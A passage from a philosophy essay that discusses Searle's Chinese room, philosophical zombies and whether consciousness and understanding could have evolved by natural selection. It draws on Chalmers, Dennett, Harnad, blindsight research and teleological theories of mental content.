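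A person knows less about other people's minds than about her own, and Searle addressed this difficulty in 1980 under the name "the other-minds reply". His critics argued that we know only from behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves as well, we must, to be consistent, say that it understands too. Searle answered that the question was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that what he attributes cannot be just computation and its output, because these can exist without the mental state. He added that the cognitive sciences presuppose that minds are real and knowable, just as the physical sciences presuppose that physical objects are.

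According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that presuppositions are sometimes false, and that the ones we make about our own species don't help with visitors from another planet. Withholding judgement until after a brain scan or a post-mortem could offend them, which might be risky.

Searle can't answer the mutation story by presupposing that other people have minds. That presupposition is a reasonable reply to an ordinary sceptic, who says only that other people might lack minds, but someone who accepts every premise of the story has a positive reason to think that other people do lack minds.

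Searle could give a better reply. The mutant's brain has a simpler design, so a good enough anatomist could tell it from an ordinary one. If the woman learns that her neighbours' brains work the same way as hers, she can conclude that they understand too, because she knows that her own brain produces understanding, and Searle held that the same causes have the same effects. She would be less sure about the visitors from another planet.

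### Chalmers's zombies

The zombies that Chalmers describes in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) are physically identical to us and lack only experience, so anatomy could not distinguish them from us. He does not think they could exist in our world. In a paper that he lists among his own in *Zombies on the web*, he goes further and argues that in the actual world anything with the same functional organisation as a conscious being will also be conscious.

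The 2008 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on zombies likewise reports that philosophers usually assume zombies cannot exist in our world, and ask whether they are possible in some broader sense. It adapts Saul Kripke's idea of God creating the whole physical universe. If God must then do something more to make anyone conscious, the physical facts do not settle who is conscious, and physicalism is false, since it holds that everything is physical. Chalmers uses his zombies to argue that physicalism is false.

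No mutation could produce one of these zombies. A mutation is a physical change in a creature's DNA, and a physical duplicate of a person has the same DNA as that person. The duplicate also needs the same food and leaves the same number of children, so its brain cannot use less energy and it has no reproductive advantage. It could not spread by drift either, since drift requires an inherited difference, and there is none. The argument therefore fails to get from a mutant whose brain uses less energy to a population of zombies.

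Cole's puzzle carries over in another form. If the laws of our world always join experience to a certain kind of brain, then selection for that kind of brain brings experience with it. We can still ask why the laws join them, but no fact about our ancestors' survival would explain why. The mutation story doesn't support Chalmers's case against physicalism, because its mutant has a different brain from ours, and a physicalist can accept that a different brain might lack a mind.

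### Pleasure, pain and benefit

If experience accompanies the brain's work but has no influence on it, it is odd that our feelings suit our needs so well. The American psychologist and philosopher William James used this fit to argue against the automaton-theory, his name for the nineteenth-century version of the claim that consciousness is epiphenomenal. The biologist T. H. Huxley, who defended the theory, had compared an animal's consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does not affect how the engine runs.

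In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James observed that starvation, suffocation and burns are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Herbert Spencer had explained this pattern by natural selection, which would kill off animals that enjoyed what harmed them. James agreed that an animal would die within four or five minutes if it enjoyed suffocating and this pleasure made it put its head under water. But he pointed out that Spencer's explanation works only if feelings affect what animals do. If they don't, selection could not have matched pleasure to what helps animals or pain to what harms them, and burning could just as easily be pleasant and breathing agonizing.

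James knew that some people enjoy getting drunk, but he said such exceptions concern experiences that are not vital or not universal. He cited the physiologist Fick's remark that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or be able to drink it safely. James also noticed that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when we act from habit. He thought we should expect this if the function of consciousness were to steer a brain too unstable to steer itself.

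The standard reply, which the philosopher Frank Jackson first gave in 1982, is that experience may be a by-product. Polar bears evolved thick coats for warmth, and the weight came with the thickness. Similarly, natural selection may have favoured the brain states that make us pull away from a fire, and the pain may come with them.

Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, shows that James had already considered by-products. James explained the morbid fear of heights as one, because it varies enormously from person to person and does more harm than good. Klein argues that the pains and pleasures of vital processes are different, because they form a complex pattern that is the same in everyone. Virtually all of us would find it worse to pass a gallstone than to have chapped lips, and worse to break a leg than to pull out a hair. Biologists treat this kind of complexity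 as a sign of selection. They believed that the pecten, an intricate structure full of blood vessels in birds' eyes, was an adaptation long before they had a good explanation of what it does.

The complexity of feelings alone doesn't show that natural selection favored them, because a by-product can get its complexity from whatever produces it. A pecten in front of a lamp would cast an intricate shadow, and pectens from other birds of the same species would cast similar ones, but the shadow never helped a bird have more chicks. Similarly, if each kind of brain state comes with its own feeling, a complex set of brain states will come with a complex set of feelings.

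This does not explain why feelings fit the behaviour they accompany. If they were all reversed, the brain state that makes us drop a hot pan would feel delightful and the one that makes us drink would feel dreadful. The pattern would be just as complex and universal, and if feelings have no effects, we would drop the pan just as fast. Someone who thinks that experience is epiphenomenal therefore has to attribute the actual arrangement to luck or to an unexplained law of nature, which makes the view less likely but does not refute it.

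Conscious understanding also fits what we do. Cooks who hear an order for a hamburger do not normally experience it as an order for pancakes. If the experience had no effects, natural selection could not have produced this match either. Neither argument will persuade someone who believes that we are zombies, because both rely on the fact that we have such experiences. And if feelings do have effects, it follows only that a creature without them would need something else to produce those effects.

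### Would zombies talk about minds?

If people with minds talked in ways that zombies never would, their talk could be public evidence that they have minds. In *Conversations with Zombies*, Moody (1994) imagined a world much like ours whose people are zombies, meaning that they have no experiences. He added a "z" to mental words when applying them to zombies. A zombie who "understands-z" Chinese can do what Chinese speakers do but has no experience of understanding it.

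Moody expected the zombies' mathematics and natural science to look much like ours, but their philosophy to have gaps. They might wake with apparent memories that did not fit their other beliefs, and call this dreaming, but they would not see why anyone thought dreams were experiences. Nor could they make sense of the inverted spectrum, the puzzle about whether one person's experience of red might be like another's experience of green. Moody also mentioned the *Terminator* films, which occasionally show the world through a robot's eyes, with readouts along the bottom of the screen. Human viewers take this as a kind of inner seeing, an idea he thought zombies would have no use for. A single zombie who grew up among us could learn to talk as we do about all these things, and so go undetected. But Moody claimed that a community of zombies could never have originated such talk, and that its absence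 would reveal them as zombies.

Flanagan and Polger answered with stories about how zombies might come to use words like "seeing" and "dreams". Zombies who sometimes walked into trees would learn to shout a warning, and could start to say that someone was "seeing" when their light receptors pointed the right way. If their speech centres stayed active while they recharged at night, they might report the results in the morning and call them "dreams". A zombie philosopher could then have a problem of other minds, because she could wonder whether other zombies' reports had the same causes as her own. Flanagan and Polger thought such a history extremely unlikely, but they only needed to show that it was possible.

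Dennett objected even to "unlikely", because if zombies are our behavioural twins, they are exactly as likely as we are to develop a vocabulary for the mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar view by asking what a designer would have to build. In *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1995), he argued that zombies could behave like human beings only if they had a useful "pseudo-consciousness", which would share all the observable qualities of human consciousness.

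Moody said only that his zombies behave in ways "very similar" to ours. If they are exact duplicates, Dennett is right by definition. If they match us only in activities such as hunting, trading and raising children, it is an open question whether they would ever invent talk about experience. This looser comparison is the one that matters for evolution, as in the example of the hunter who could not have discussed Brontë.

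Even on the looser comparison, our own talk may not show that we have minds. In the mutation story, the first mutants grow up among people with minds and learn to speak from them, and Moody allowed that zombies in that position could become glib. We might have inherited the word "dream" from people who really had dreams, even if the last of them died long ago. Newer ideas would be better evidence. John Locke described the inverted spectrum in the seventeenth century, long after any takeover that finished in the Stone Age, so if zombies could not have thought of it, he was not a zombie.

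But Flanagan and Polger offered an explanation for this case too. A zombie might have two wiring faults. The first makes green light put it into the state that makes other zombies say "red", and the second makes that state produce the word "green". It would name every colour correctly, and zombie philosophers could wonder which of their neighbours had these faults. Moody's evidence is therefore only as strong as his claim about what zombies could not invent. He supported that claim with examples but did not explain how people come to have such ideas.

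### Can natural selection detect a mind?

Harnad (2000) argues in *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker* that natural selection can't detect minds any better than we can. (The blind watchmaker is Richard Dawkins's name for natural selection.) He challenges anyone who thinks consciousness is an adaptation to name the advantage of doing something consciously, and then to explain how the same mechanism would lose that advantage if it worked unconsciously. Pain, for example, makes an animal spare an injured leg and avoid whatever injured it. An animal that detected the damage and behaved the same way without feeling anything would do just as well.

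Harnad sets out a series of increasingly strict tests. To pass T2, a machine must write letters for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from a human pen pal. For T3, it must also deal with people and objects as we do, so it has to be a robot. For T4, its nervous system must also match ours, down to the molecules. Harnad thinks that evolution selected our T3 abilities and would not favor one way of producing them over another. Only the candidate itself can know whether it has a mind.

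Robots that pass T3 equally well may need different amounts of food, and natural selection can act on that difference. Harnad partly allows for this when he says that bodily differences can matter if they affect survival. His challenge also assumes that we could remove consciousness without changing the mechanism. Dennett compares this to removing an animal's health while all its organs keep working perfectly. Nobody can explain how the animal would then lose the advantages of health, yet we do not conclude that health has no advantages. The challenge fails if consciousness is a matter of how certain mechanisms work. If consciousness is something separate, the challenge is fair, but Harnad needs another argument to show that it is separate.

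Even if Harnad is right that natural selection cannot distinguish creatures with minds from mindless ones that behave identically, it does not follow that we are zombies. A blindfolded shopper who chooses ripe tomatoes by smell and touch will come home with red ones, because ripe tomatoes are red. Similarly, selection for what people can do will produce minds if nothing mindless can do all of it. Harnad himself suspects that no mindless mechanism could pass T3, and he would give civil rights to a robot that passed it. This is a judgement about what is likely, not a proof, but anyone who shares it has no reason to think we are zombies.

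Other scientists think the question is not worth debating. In *Newton's Flaming Laser Sword* (2004), the mathematician Mike Alder proposed that we should not dispute a proposition unless we can show by precise logic or mathematics that it has observable consequences. He mentioned Searle's Chinese rooms as an example. If someone asks whether a program really thinks or only simulates thinking, a scientist will ask what procedure would distinguish the two, and will not accept thinking hard about the question as such a procedure.

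Alder admitted that his rule seems to cut out almost everything along with the nonsense, and advised using it very cautiously. Maindonald (2021), in *Newton's Laser Sword, and Farts*, took him to be conceding that Dennett was right to say there is no philosophy-free science. The rule is itself philosophical, since no observation could show that we ought to follow it.

Even if we follow the rule, we may still argue about the mutant, because its brain differs from ours and, if the story is right, it has more descendants. The rule excludes only zombies like Chalmers's, which no outsider could ever detect. But a difference that outsiders cannot detect may matter a great deal to the person concerned. Suppose a hospital has two drugs that keep a patient still during surgery and leave no memory of it, but only one stops the pain. A patient has good reason to ask beforehand which one she will get,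 even if her surgeon could not detect the difference with any instrument.

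## Why would understanding evolve if something without it could do as well?

Cole's puzzle about how understanding could have evolved is still open, and Searle can answer it in three ways. He can say that understanding affects what people do, even though something else could have had the same effects. He can say that no creature with that substitute ever competed with our ancestors. Or he can say that understanding came along with another trait that selection did favour. A defender of Searle can hold all three at once.

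### Legs and wheels

As Moody put the puzzle, selection acts on behaviour and not on subjective states, so if the behaviour does not require consciousness, selection neither favours nor disfavours consciousness. But travelling doesn't require legs either, since a cart travels on wheels. It hardly follows that a horse's legs do nothing, or that selection didn't favour them, since a foal born without legs would soon die.

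To learn what legs do for a horse, we should compare it with a horse that has lost its legs and got nothing in exchange. Comparing it with a cart shows only whether there is another way to travel. The claim that some possible creature behaves as we do without understanding is like the comparison with the cart. It leaves open what would happen to a person who lost the ability to understand and got no substitute, and most such people would do very badly.

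Flanagan and Polger defend the claim that Moody attacked, which they call conscious inessentialism. It holds that any intelligent activity we perform consciously could in principle be performed without consciousness. They deny that this makes consciousness useless to us, because it may be inessential to intelligent life in general and still essential to our particular type. They suspect that in humans it helps with learning and radically influences behaviour. We need evidence beyond stories about zombies to find out how we actually work, since those stories are only about how we might have worked.

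Searle has been charged with making understanding epiphenomenal, but a thing can have effects without being defined by them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he states flatly that behaviour and causal relations are irrelevant to the existence of conscious states, which sounds like an admission that those states have no effects. But he was talking about what consciousness is. On the same page he wrote that conscious states connect what happens to us with what we do, and that in evolution the conscious mind has served to control behaviour.

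Harnad would reject the comparison with a horse. He asked what an animal would lose if its consciousness disappeared but all its mechanisms stayed the same, whereas a foal without legs is missing one of its mechanisms. To answer him, Searle needs to explain how consciousness relates to the mechanism.

### A feature of the brain

In the account he called biological naturalism, Searle compared thirst with the liquidity of water and with solidity. No single molecule in a hammer is solid, but the hammer is, because of the way its molecules hold together. Its solidity lets it drive in a nail, and the behaviour of the molecules fully explains how. Nobody concludes from this that solidity is epiphenomenal, or asks why a hammer needs to be solid when an arrangement of molecules would do as well.

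Searle accepted that everything consciousness does can be explained in terms of neurons. So in his view, Harnad's animal, which keeps all its mechanisms and loses only its consciousness, would be like a hammer that stopped being solid while its molecules stayed in place. Searle later told neuroscientists that causing conscious states is one of the brain's chief functions, and that studying the brain without them would be like studying the stomach without digestion.

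Searle's comparison with solidity is hard to reconcile with his claim that consciousness is irreducible. Scientists found that moving molecules cause the sensation of heat, and then redefined heat as the movement, leaving the sensation out. Searle thought they could never do the same for pain, because the sensation is what interests us. Since heat is the movement of molecules, we don't need to ask what heat adds once that movement explains why a kettle boils. But if the firing of neurons explains why a hand leaves a hot stove, and no description of neurons captures the pain, we may well ask what the pain contributed.

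Searle replied that irreducibility is a trivial result of how we choose to define our words, and has no deep consequences. He also thought that if we fully understood the brain, it would seem obvious that a brain in a certain state had to be conscious. We already find it inconceivable, he pointed out, that a screaming man with his foot caught in a punch press is not in pain. Searle may have been right, but nobody fully understands the brain yet, so the comparison with solidity rests on a hope about what neuroscience will find. If he was right, Cole's puzzle disappears, because selection for a certain way of working would be selection for understanding.

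### Would the zombie ever have been born?

Human understanding only had to be better than whatever other brains appeared among our ancestors. Horses' legs, similarly, only had to be better than the legs of other horses. Wheels are very efficient on flat ground, but horses never had to compete with wheeled relatives, because a freely turning wheel is hard to supply with blood and nerves, and a partly evolved wheel would be useless.

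One of Searle's own stories illustrates how much work it might take to get the same abilities without consciousness. He imagined engineers whose robots are too crude for the delicate work on a production line. The engineers know enough about the brain to give the robots a low level of consciousness, which lets them make finer discriminations and do a better job. But the conscious robots are miserable, so the engineers start a research project to build a robot with the same abilities from hardware that they know cannot support consciousness. They succeed, and the unhappy robots retire.

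Searle told this story to show that behaviour is distinct from consciousness, and it makes the zombie seem possible. But the engineers needed a theory of consciousness, a free choice of materials and a fresh start. Natural selection makes small changes to animals that already have brains, and each change must leave an animal that can survive and breed. Flanagan and Polger asked whether there were ever zombie hominids who lost out to our ancestors, and if not, why not. Fossil skulls couldn't tell us whether such hominids existed. If a brain without understanding was many changes away from any brain that existed, that would explain why it never won out.

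The earlier population example assumed that a single mutation produced the zombie. Suppose instead that two are needed, each found in one birth in 100,000, and that the first is harmful by itself because it impairs understanding before the second supplies a substitute. Carriers of the first leave 5% fewer offspring. Among 10,000 people, a new carrier appears about every ten generations, and the carrier's line will include about 20 people before it dies out. The chance that one of those 20 also has the second mutation is about 1 in 5,000. Even then, a zombie with a 1% advantage has only a 2% chance of founding a lasting line. The expected wait is therefore 10 × 5,000 × 50 = 2.5 million generations, or more than 60 million years. If the first mutation were harmless, its carriers could persist by chance, and the wait would fall to some hundreds of thousands of years.

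So it matters a lot how many changes separate us from the zombie, and Searle gives us no way to count them. Rapaport (1985) complained that Searle never specified precisely what the brain's causal powers are, and called this the biggest gap in his argument. If those powers depend on the whole organisation of the brain, the zombie is probably many changes away, but if they depend on some chemical that doesn't affect which neurons fire, a single mutation might produce one. The thought experiments about replacing neurons with silicon chips bear on which of these is more likely.

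### Replacing the neurons

In *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary published with Searle's 1980 paper, Pylyshyn (1980) imagined surgeons replacing more and more of your brain cells with integrated circuits, each with exactly the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. Pylyshyn thought that, on Searle's view, you would probably keep speaking just as you do now but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Your words would become noises that the circuits caused you to make. Pylyshyn meant this to sound absurd. Like Dennett, he made fun of the idea that the brain secretes intentionality, asking whether a chemist could test for it by titration.

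In 1992 Searle described an operation of this sort from the patient's point of view. You are going blind, so doctors implant silicon chips in your visual cortex. Your sight returns, but your brain keeps deteriorating, and eventually you can hear the chips rattling inside your skull. Searle considered three possible outcomes.

Your mental life might continue as before, because the chips have the power to produce it. Searle accepted that this is logically possible, but he thought it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. Only two years earlier, he had written that, for all we know, it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips.

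Or your consciousness might eventually shrink to nothing while your behaviour stays the same. As it shrinks, the doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going totally blind, but you hear your own voice, out of your control, telling them that you see a red object.

Or your mind might be unaffected while you lose control of your body. You hear the doctors say you are brain dead and they might as well unplug you, but you cannot tell them they are wrong. Searle noted that something like this really happens to patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who can be completely paralysed but fully conscious.

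Searle concluded that behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for having a mind. The case of paralysis does show that it isn't necessary, but the case of shrinking consciousness is less convincing as evidence that it isn't sufficient. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objected that even if the voice you hear isn't yours, it may be someone else's. While you are dying, another consciousness that uses your name and remembers your childhood may be taking over your body. Searle had just admitted that a silicon consciousness is logically possible, so he cannot assume that there is none here. Dennett added that neither you nor the doctors could find out whether there is one. Cole and Block raised the same difficulty about the man who memorises the rule book.

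Your wish to cry out also poses a problem. In Pylyshyn's version, each chip sends exactly the signals that the old cell would have sent, so your remaining neurons behave just as they would in a healthy brain. But in a healthy brain you would not be thinking in horror that you are going blind, and if neurons cause thoughts, as Searle believed, a new thought requires some change in what the neurons do. Searle could reply that his chips match only the inputs and outputs of the nervous system as a whole, which is how he described them at one point. The remaining neurons could then be doing something unusual. But that would not answer Pylyshyn, whose chips match the brain cell by cell.

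In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses a thought experiment to argue that functional organisation fully determines conscious experience. "Qualia" means what experiences are like. Suppose that a woman is conscious and that a copy of her, with a chip in place of every neuron, is not. We can imagine a long series of people between them, each with one more chip than the last. Somewhere in the series consciousness disappears. If it vanishes all at once, replacing a single neuron among billions ends all experience. Otherwise it fades. A woman in the middle of the series looks at a ripe tomato and experiences a washed-out pink. She says and sincerely judges that it looks bright red, because her brain is organised in the same way as the first woman's. She is alert and reasonable but wrong about this and everything else she experiences.

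Chalmers found this very implausible. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see, a condition known as Anton's syndrome. But they walk into furniture and invent descriptions of what is in front of them, so their brains are clearly not working normally, whereas the woman's brain is.

The dancing qualia thought experiment is similar. The woman has a spare visual system made of chips, which would give her an experience of blue where her neurons give her an experience of red. As a surgeon switches back and forth between the two, her experience of the tomato alternates between red and blue. She never notices, because noticing would require a difference in how her brain is organised.

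A defender of Searle may ask why we should believe the woman whose brain is half chips when she reports seeing bright red, if we wouldn't believe the same report from a brain made entirely of chips. The chips were designed to preserve her judgement, so the fact that she makes it is no evidence either way. This objection seems right, but it shows only that the fading is possible. Chalmers accepted that it is logically possible and argued only that it is unlikely in the actual world.

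The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on anaesthesia which suggests that people lose consciousness when drugs disrupt the connections and the flow of information across the cortex. Evidence that consciousness depends on this flow of information would favour functionalists, while evidence that it depends on something biological below the level of whole neurons would favour Searle.

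Searle would be better off in the evolutionary argument if Chalmers were right. On Chalmers's view, a mutation cannot remove experience without changing the organisation of the brain, so a zombie would need a different organisation and probably many mutations. On Searle's view, the material may matter as well, so a small change in the chemistry of neurons that left all their signals unchanged might in principle be enough to remove a mind. The more sharply Searle separates the brain's power to produce understanding from its power to control behaviour, the easier it is to imagine a mutant that has lost only the first.

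### The green balls

Even if understanding did nothing for our ancestors, it might have spread along with a trait that helped them. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy, a closed tube divided into levels by discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. The balls inside come in several sizes, and all the balls of one size have the same colour. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. There has therefore been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size only, because a ball gets through a hole because of its size, not its colour.

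The blindfolded shopper selected for ripeness, and this was also selection of red tomatoes because the ripe ones were red. In the same way, if brains that can cope with an unpredictable world always produce understanding, selection for coping would also be selection of understanding, which would answer Cole's question.

Searle said something similar when he addressed the evolutionary challenge in 1992. He called it "excessively crude Darwinism" to assume that every inherited trait must bring an advantage. His dog had an unlearned passion for chasing tennis balls, but nobody thinks dogs were selected for that. Humans weren't selected for alpine skiing either, although Searle was sure that its appeal has a biological basis.

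These are rather weak examples. A dog that chases balls is presumably using an instinct for chasing prey, which was very useful to its ancestors. This shows that a useful trait can have a useless application, but a critic will ask which useful trait understanding is an application of. Searle should also not want understanding to be like the colour of the green balls, which would fall through the same holes if someone painted them purple. If understanding were a by-product in this way, it would be epiphenomenal after all, and Searle would have explained why we have it only by admitting that it does nothing. Someone who thinks of understanding as Searle thought of solidity does not have to admit this.

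In a 2000 paper, Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham tried to show that conscious experience is more than a by-product. They relied on the rule that complexity is a sign of selection, as Klein later did. Their evidence that experience is complex came from clinical cases in which brain damage removes one part of it and leaves the rest. This gives us some reason to think that experience is an adaptation, even before we know what it does. That helps Searle because the usual argument starts from the effects of consciousness, so it doesn't work against anyone who doubts that it has any. But a by-product can also be complex, like the pecten's shadow, and brain damage could remove parts of experience one at a time even if experience had no effects.

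In 1995 Flanagan and Polger demanded a convincing adaptive story and found none. Polger later became less insistent. In a 2002 chapter, he and Flanagan separated the question of whether a kind of consciousness is an adaptation from the question of whether it is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects. Dreams, for example, may never have helped anyone survive, but they can still have effects, as when a person wakes sweating from a nightmare. This distinction helps Searle somewhat, because he can say that understanding has effects without explaining how each of them helped his ancestors reproduce.

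### The pianist and the driver

Searle thought the main advantage of consciousness was that it gives us "much greater powers of discrimination than unconscious mechanisms would have", along with more flexibility and creativity. Conscious perception gives an organism information about the world, and conscious action lets it use that information to change the world. He supported this with cases described by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, whose patients carried on with what they were doing during epileptic seizures that made them unconscious. A serious piano student would pause briefly and then go on playing with considerable dexterity. Another man kept walking home through busy streets and later could not remember part of the journey. A third kept driving, but might later discover that he had run one or more red lights.

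All three were doing things they had done many times before. Searle thought that the brain can carry out a memorised routine without consciousness, and that consciousness adds the flexibility to depart from it, as a driver must when the light turns red. But a seizure disrupts much in the brain besides consciousness. It may have impaired the driver's attention directly, in which case he would have missed the lights whether or not he was conscious.

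Searle did not say so, but his claim must also be limited to the unconscious mechanisms that living things actually have. It cannot cover every unconscious mechanism, because his miserable robots eventually gave way to unconscious ones with exactly the same powers of discrimination. His other example, plants that turn towards the light, do make much cruder distinctions than the human eye does, but plants also lack a retina and a brain, so their lack of consciousness may not explain the difference.

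Flanagan and Polger raised a further objection that applies to most theories of this kind. One popular theory is that the brain does many things at once, and that consciousness is a single stream which brings only the most important information to a control centre. They replied that this explains why the control centre gets selected information, but not why that information has to be conscious. Another theory is that consciousness makes learning possible, because an animal must find out for itself what is dangerous or good to mate with where it lives. They replied that computers learn without being conscious, and that people often do too. Both replies are about what is possible without consciousness, not about what a human brain can do when its consciousness is missing.

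### Seeing without knowing it

For that we need people who have lost a small part of their consciousness but are otherwise awake and well. Patients with blindsight come close. Damage to the visual cortex has left them blind in part of their field of view, but when researchers make them guess about things in that area, they do far better than chance.

The best-known early patient was D.B., whom Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied in the 1970s. Surgeons had removed part of his visual cortex, and he said he saw nothing on most of his left side. Yet he could point to where a light had flashed on that side. He could also tell a horizontal line from a vertical one, and an X from an O, if they were large enough. He insisted he was only guessing, and was astonished to learn how well he had done.

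In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked one such patient, G.Y., whether there had been a stimulus in his blind field, and then had him place a small or large bet on his answer. He answered correctly about 70% of the time, so he would have won most by always betting high. But he placed the large bet on only about half of his correct answers. His brain had enough information to answer well, but he could not tell when he had used it.

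Blindsight patients also seem to make little use of the blind field unless someone prompts them. In his 1992 book, Flanagan contrasted an ordinary thirsty person, who sees a water fountain and goes over to drink, with a thirsty blindsight patient, who makes no move towards a fountain in his blind field unless pressed. If that is typical, awareness seems to be what lets us act on what we see for our own purposes. An animal that needed prompting to go to water would not survive long.

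The contrast isn't perfect. Another patient, T.N., lost his visual cortex on both sides after two strokes and normally found his way with a stick. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he had walked down a corridor full of obstacles without his stick and hit none of them. Nobody had asked him to guess where they were. So the unconscious parts of the visual system can guide some movements unprompted, and the patients mainly have trouble forming plans and giving reasons.

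In 1995, Ned Block pointed out a gap in the reasoning about the thirsty patient. The patient lacks the experience of seeing the fountain, but he also lacks access to the information, meaning he cannot use it freely in thought and speech. The lack of access may be what keeps him from drinking. Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who has trained himself to guess without prompting, so that the thought of a fountain on his left comes to him while he still sees nothing there. Such a person would get his drink. No such patient is known, as Block said. This may be because access and experience go together in the human brain, or because damage to one usually damages the other.

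Some philosophers doubt that the patients lack visual experience. Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is a very poor kind of conscious vision, and that patients who say they see nothing are being cautious about experiences too faint to describe. If he is right, we cannot use these patients to learn what vision does without consciousness.

None of this is a problem if understanding is defined functionally. A patient who can use what he sees to plan, speak and bet has an advantage over one who cannot, and natural selection can favour brains with that ability. For conscious understanding, blindsight gives Searle modest support. In humans, the only animals we can question, awareness and the flexible use of information usually disappear together, as we would expect if flexible use depended on awareness. But they would also disappear together if awareness were a by-product of flexible use.

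Recent theories of why consciousness evolved mostly concern experiences much simpler than understanding a sentence. In a 2025 paper in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor distinguished three kinds of consciousness. Basic arousal, as in pain, alarms the body when its life is in danger. General alertness lets an animal pick out one thing among many, such as smoke while someone is talking, and learn that smoke goes with fire. Reflexive consciousness lets it keep track of itself and plan ahead. In the same journal and year, Gianmarco Maldarelli and Onur Güntürkün argued that birds also have forms of consciousness, although their brains are built very differently from ours. They drew on experiments in which crows signalled whether they had seen a faint figure, and the activity of some of the crows' neurons matched the bird's response rather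 than the strength of the stimulus.

If birds and mammals evolved consciousness separately, that would be some evidence that it accompanies a useful way of working, since chance is unlikely to produce the same useless trait twice. But a crow can be alarmed and alert without understanding a word. A theory of alarm explains why the smell of smoke gets a person to leave a building, but not what a person needs in order to understand someone shouting "Fire!" in Chinese.

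## Can natural selection give a state its meaning?

A person who understands a shout of "Fire!" is in a state that is about fire. Several philosophers think natural selection can explain how a state comes to be about anything. If they are right, selection helps give creatures' states their content, as well as favouring or failing to favour creatures that already understand. In that case, the mutants in the mutation story could not continue for many generations without their states having content.

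The standard example is a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that certain fibres in a frog's optic nerve fire strongly when a small dark object moves across its field of view. In a pond such an object is usually an insect, and the frog catches it with its tongue. But a frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. Most people want to say the frog has made a mistake. If so, its signal must mean something like "fly" or "food", because a signal that meant "small dark moving thing" would have been correct.

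Pellets cause the signal just as flies do, so we can't find the mistake by looking only at what causes the signal. Teleological theories of content instead explain the mistake by what the signal is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* cites Karen Neander's definition of function. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, and so caused the genes for that part to spread or persist. A heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a thumping noise. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. Similarly, a signal whose function is to occur when there is food can sometimes occur when there is none.

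### Dretske and Millikan on the frog

Fred Dretske started from what a signal indicates. A doorbell's ring indicates that someone is pressing the button, as long as the wiring is sound. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ring doesn't indicate that, so indication can never be false. To explain how a state can be wrong, Dretske added that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The bell still has the function of indicating a visitor when a short circuit makes it ring, so its ring can represent a visitor who isn't there.

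Ruth Millikan started from how the animal uses a signal. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains her idea with the alarm calls of monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. One monkey produces the call and another "consumes" it by responding. The call means "leopard" because running into a tree is the right response to a leopard. In the frog, the eye produces the signal, and the system that controls the tongue consumes it. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan argues that this signal means food rather than "black speck" or "shadow on the retina", because food, unlike the other two, helps to explain how a flick of the tongue helped a frog pass on its genes.

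The two accounts differ when false alarms are common. DeLancey points out in *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan, that very cautious animals give warning signals when there is no danger. If a monkey gives the leopard call at every rustle in the grass, the call is a poor indicator of leopards. On Millikan's account it can still mean "leopard", because the call lasted only thanks to the few occasions when a leopard was there.

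Dretske also came to think that beliefs get their content from learning. Experience connects an inner state to a movement because of what the state indicates, and this gives the state its function. He denied that any beliefs are innate, so on his view a frog that snaps at flies by instinct has no belief about flies.

Jerry Fodor raised a problem for both accounts. In a pond without pellets, a signal that meant "fly" and a signal that meant "fly or pellet" would make the tongue flick on the same occasions. Frogs with either signal would leave the same number of descendants, so it is unclear how selection could have favoured one meaning over the other. Millikan answers, as Sober's toy suggests, that the frogs' ancestors survived because what they swallowed was nourishing, just as the green balls reached the bottom because they were small. This rules out "pellet" but leaves open whether the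 signal means "fly", "frog food" or "protein", and Millikan accepts that it is vague to that extent. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that no earlier account solves this problem and proposes a new version of the theory to address it.

### A coin tester in Panama

Dennett used the same idea to attack the distinction between original and derived intentionality. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", another chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, he described a soft-drink machine in the United States with a device for testing coins. A genuine quarter puts the device into a state Dennett called Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless slug also puts it into Q, and we call this an error. But the slug affects the device exactly as a quarter does. Q means "quarter" only because the makers, owners and users of the machine want it to detect quarters.

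Someone then ships the machine to Panama. Dennett had learned from a coin dealer that standard vending machines could not distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, because American mints had struck both from the same stock. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, Q now means "quarter-balboa" and a US quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine had arrived by mistake, Q would have meant nothing there until somebody put the machine to use.

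Searle could agree with all of this, since he held that machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett therefore asked his readers to imagine a case. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you hibernate until 2401 inside a giant robot that has to keep you alive. Nobody will supervise it, so it must find its own energy, learn from its errors, and bargain with other people's robots for fuel. It would probably do well in a Turing test. If every machine's intentionality is derived, so is this robot's, because you built it to serve your interests.

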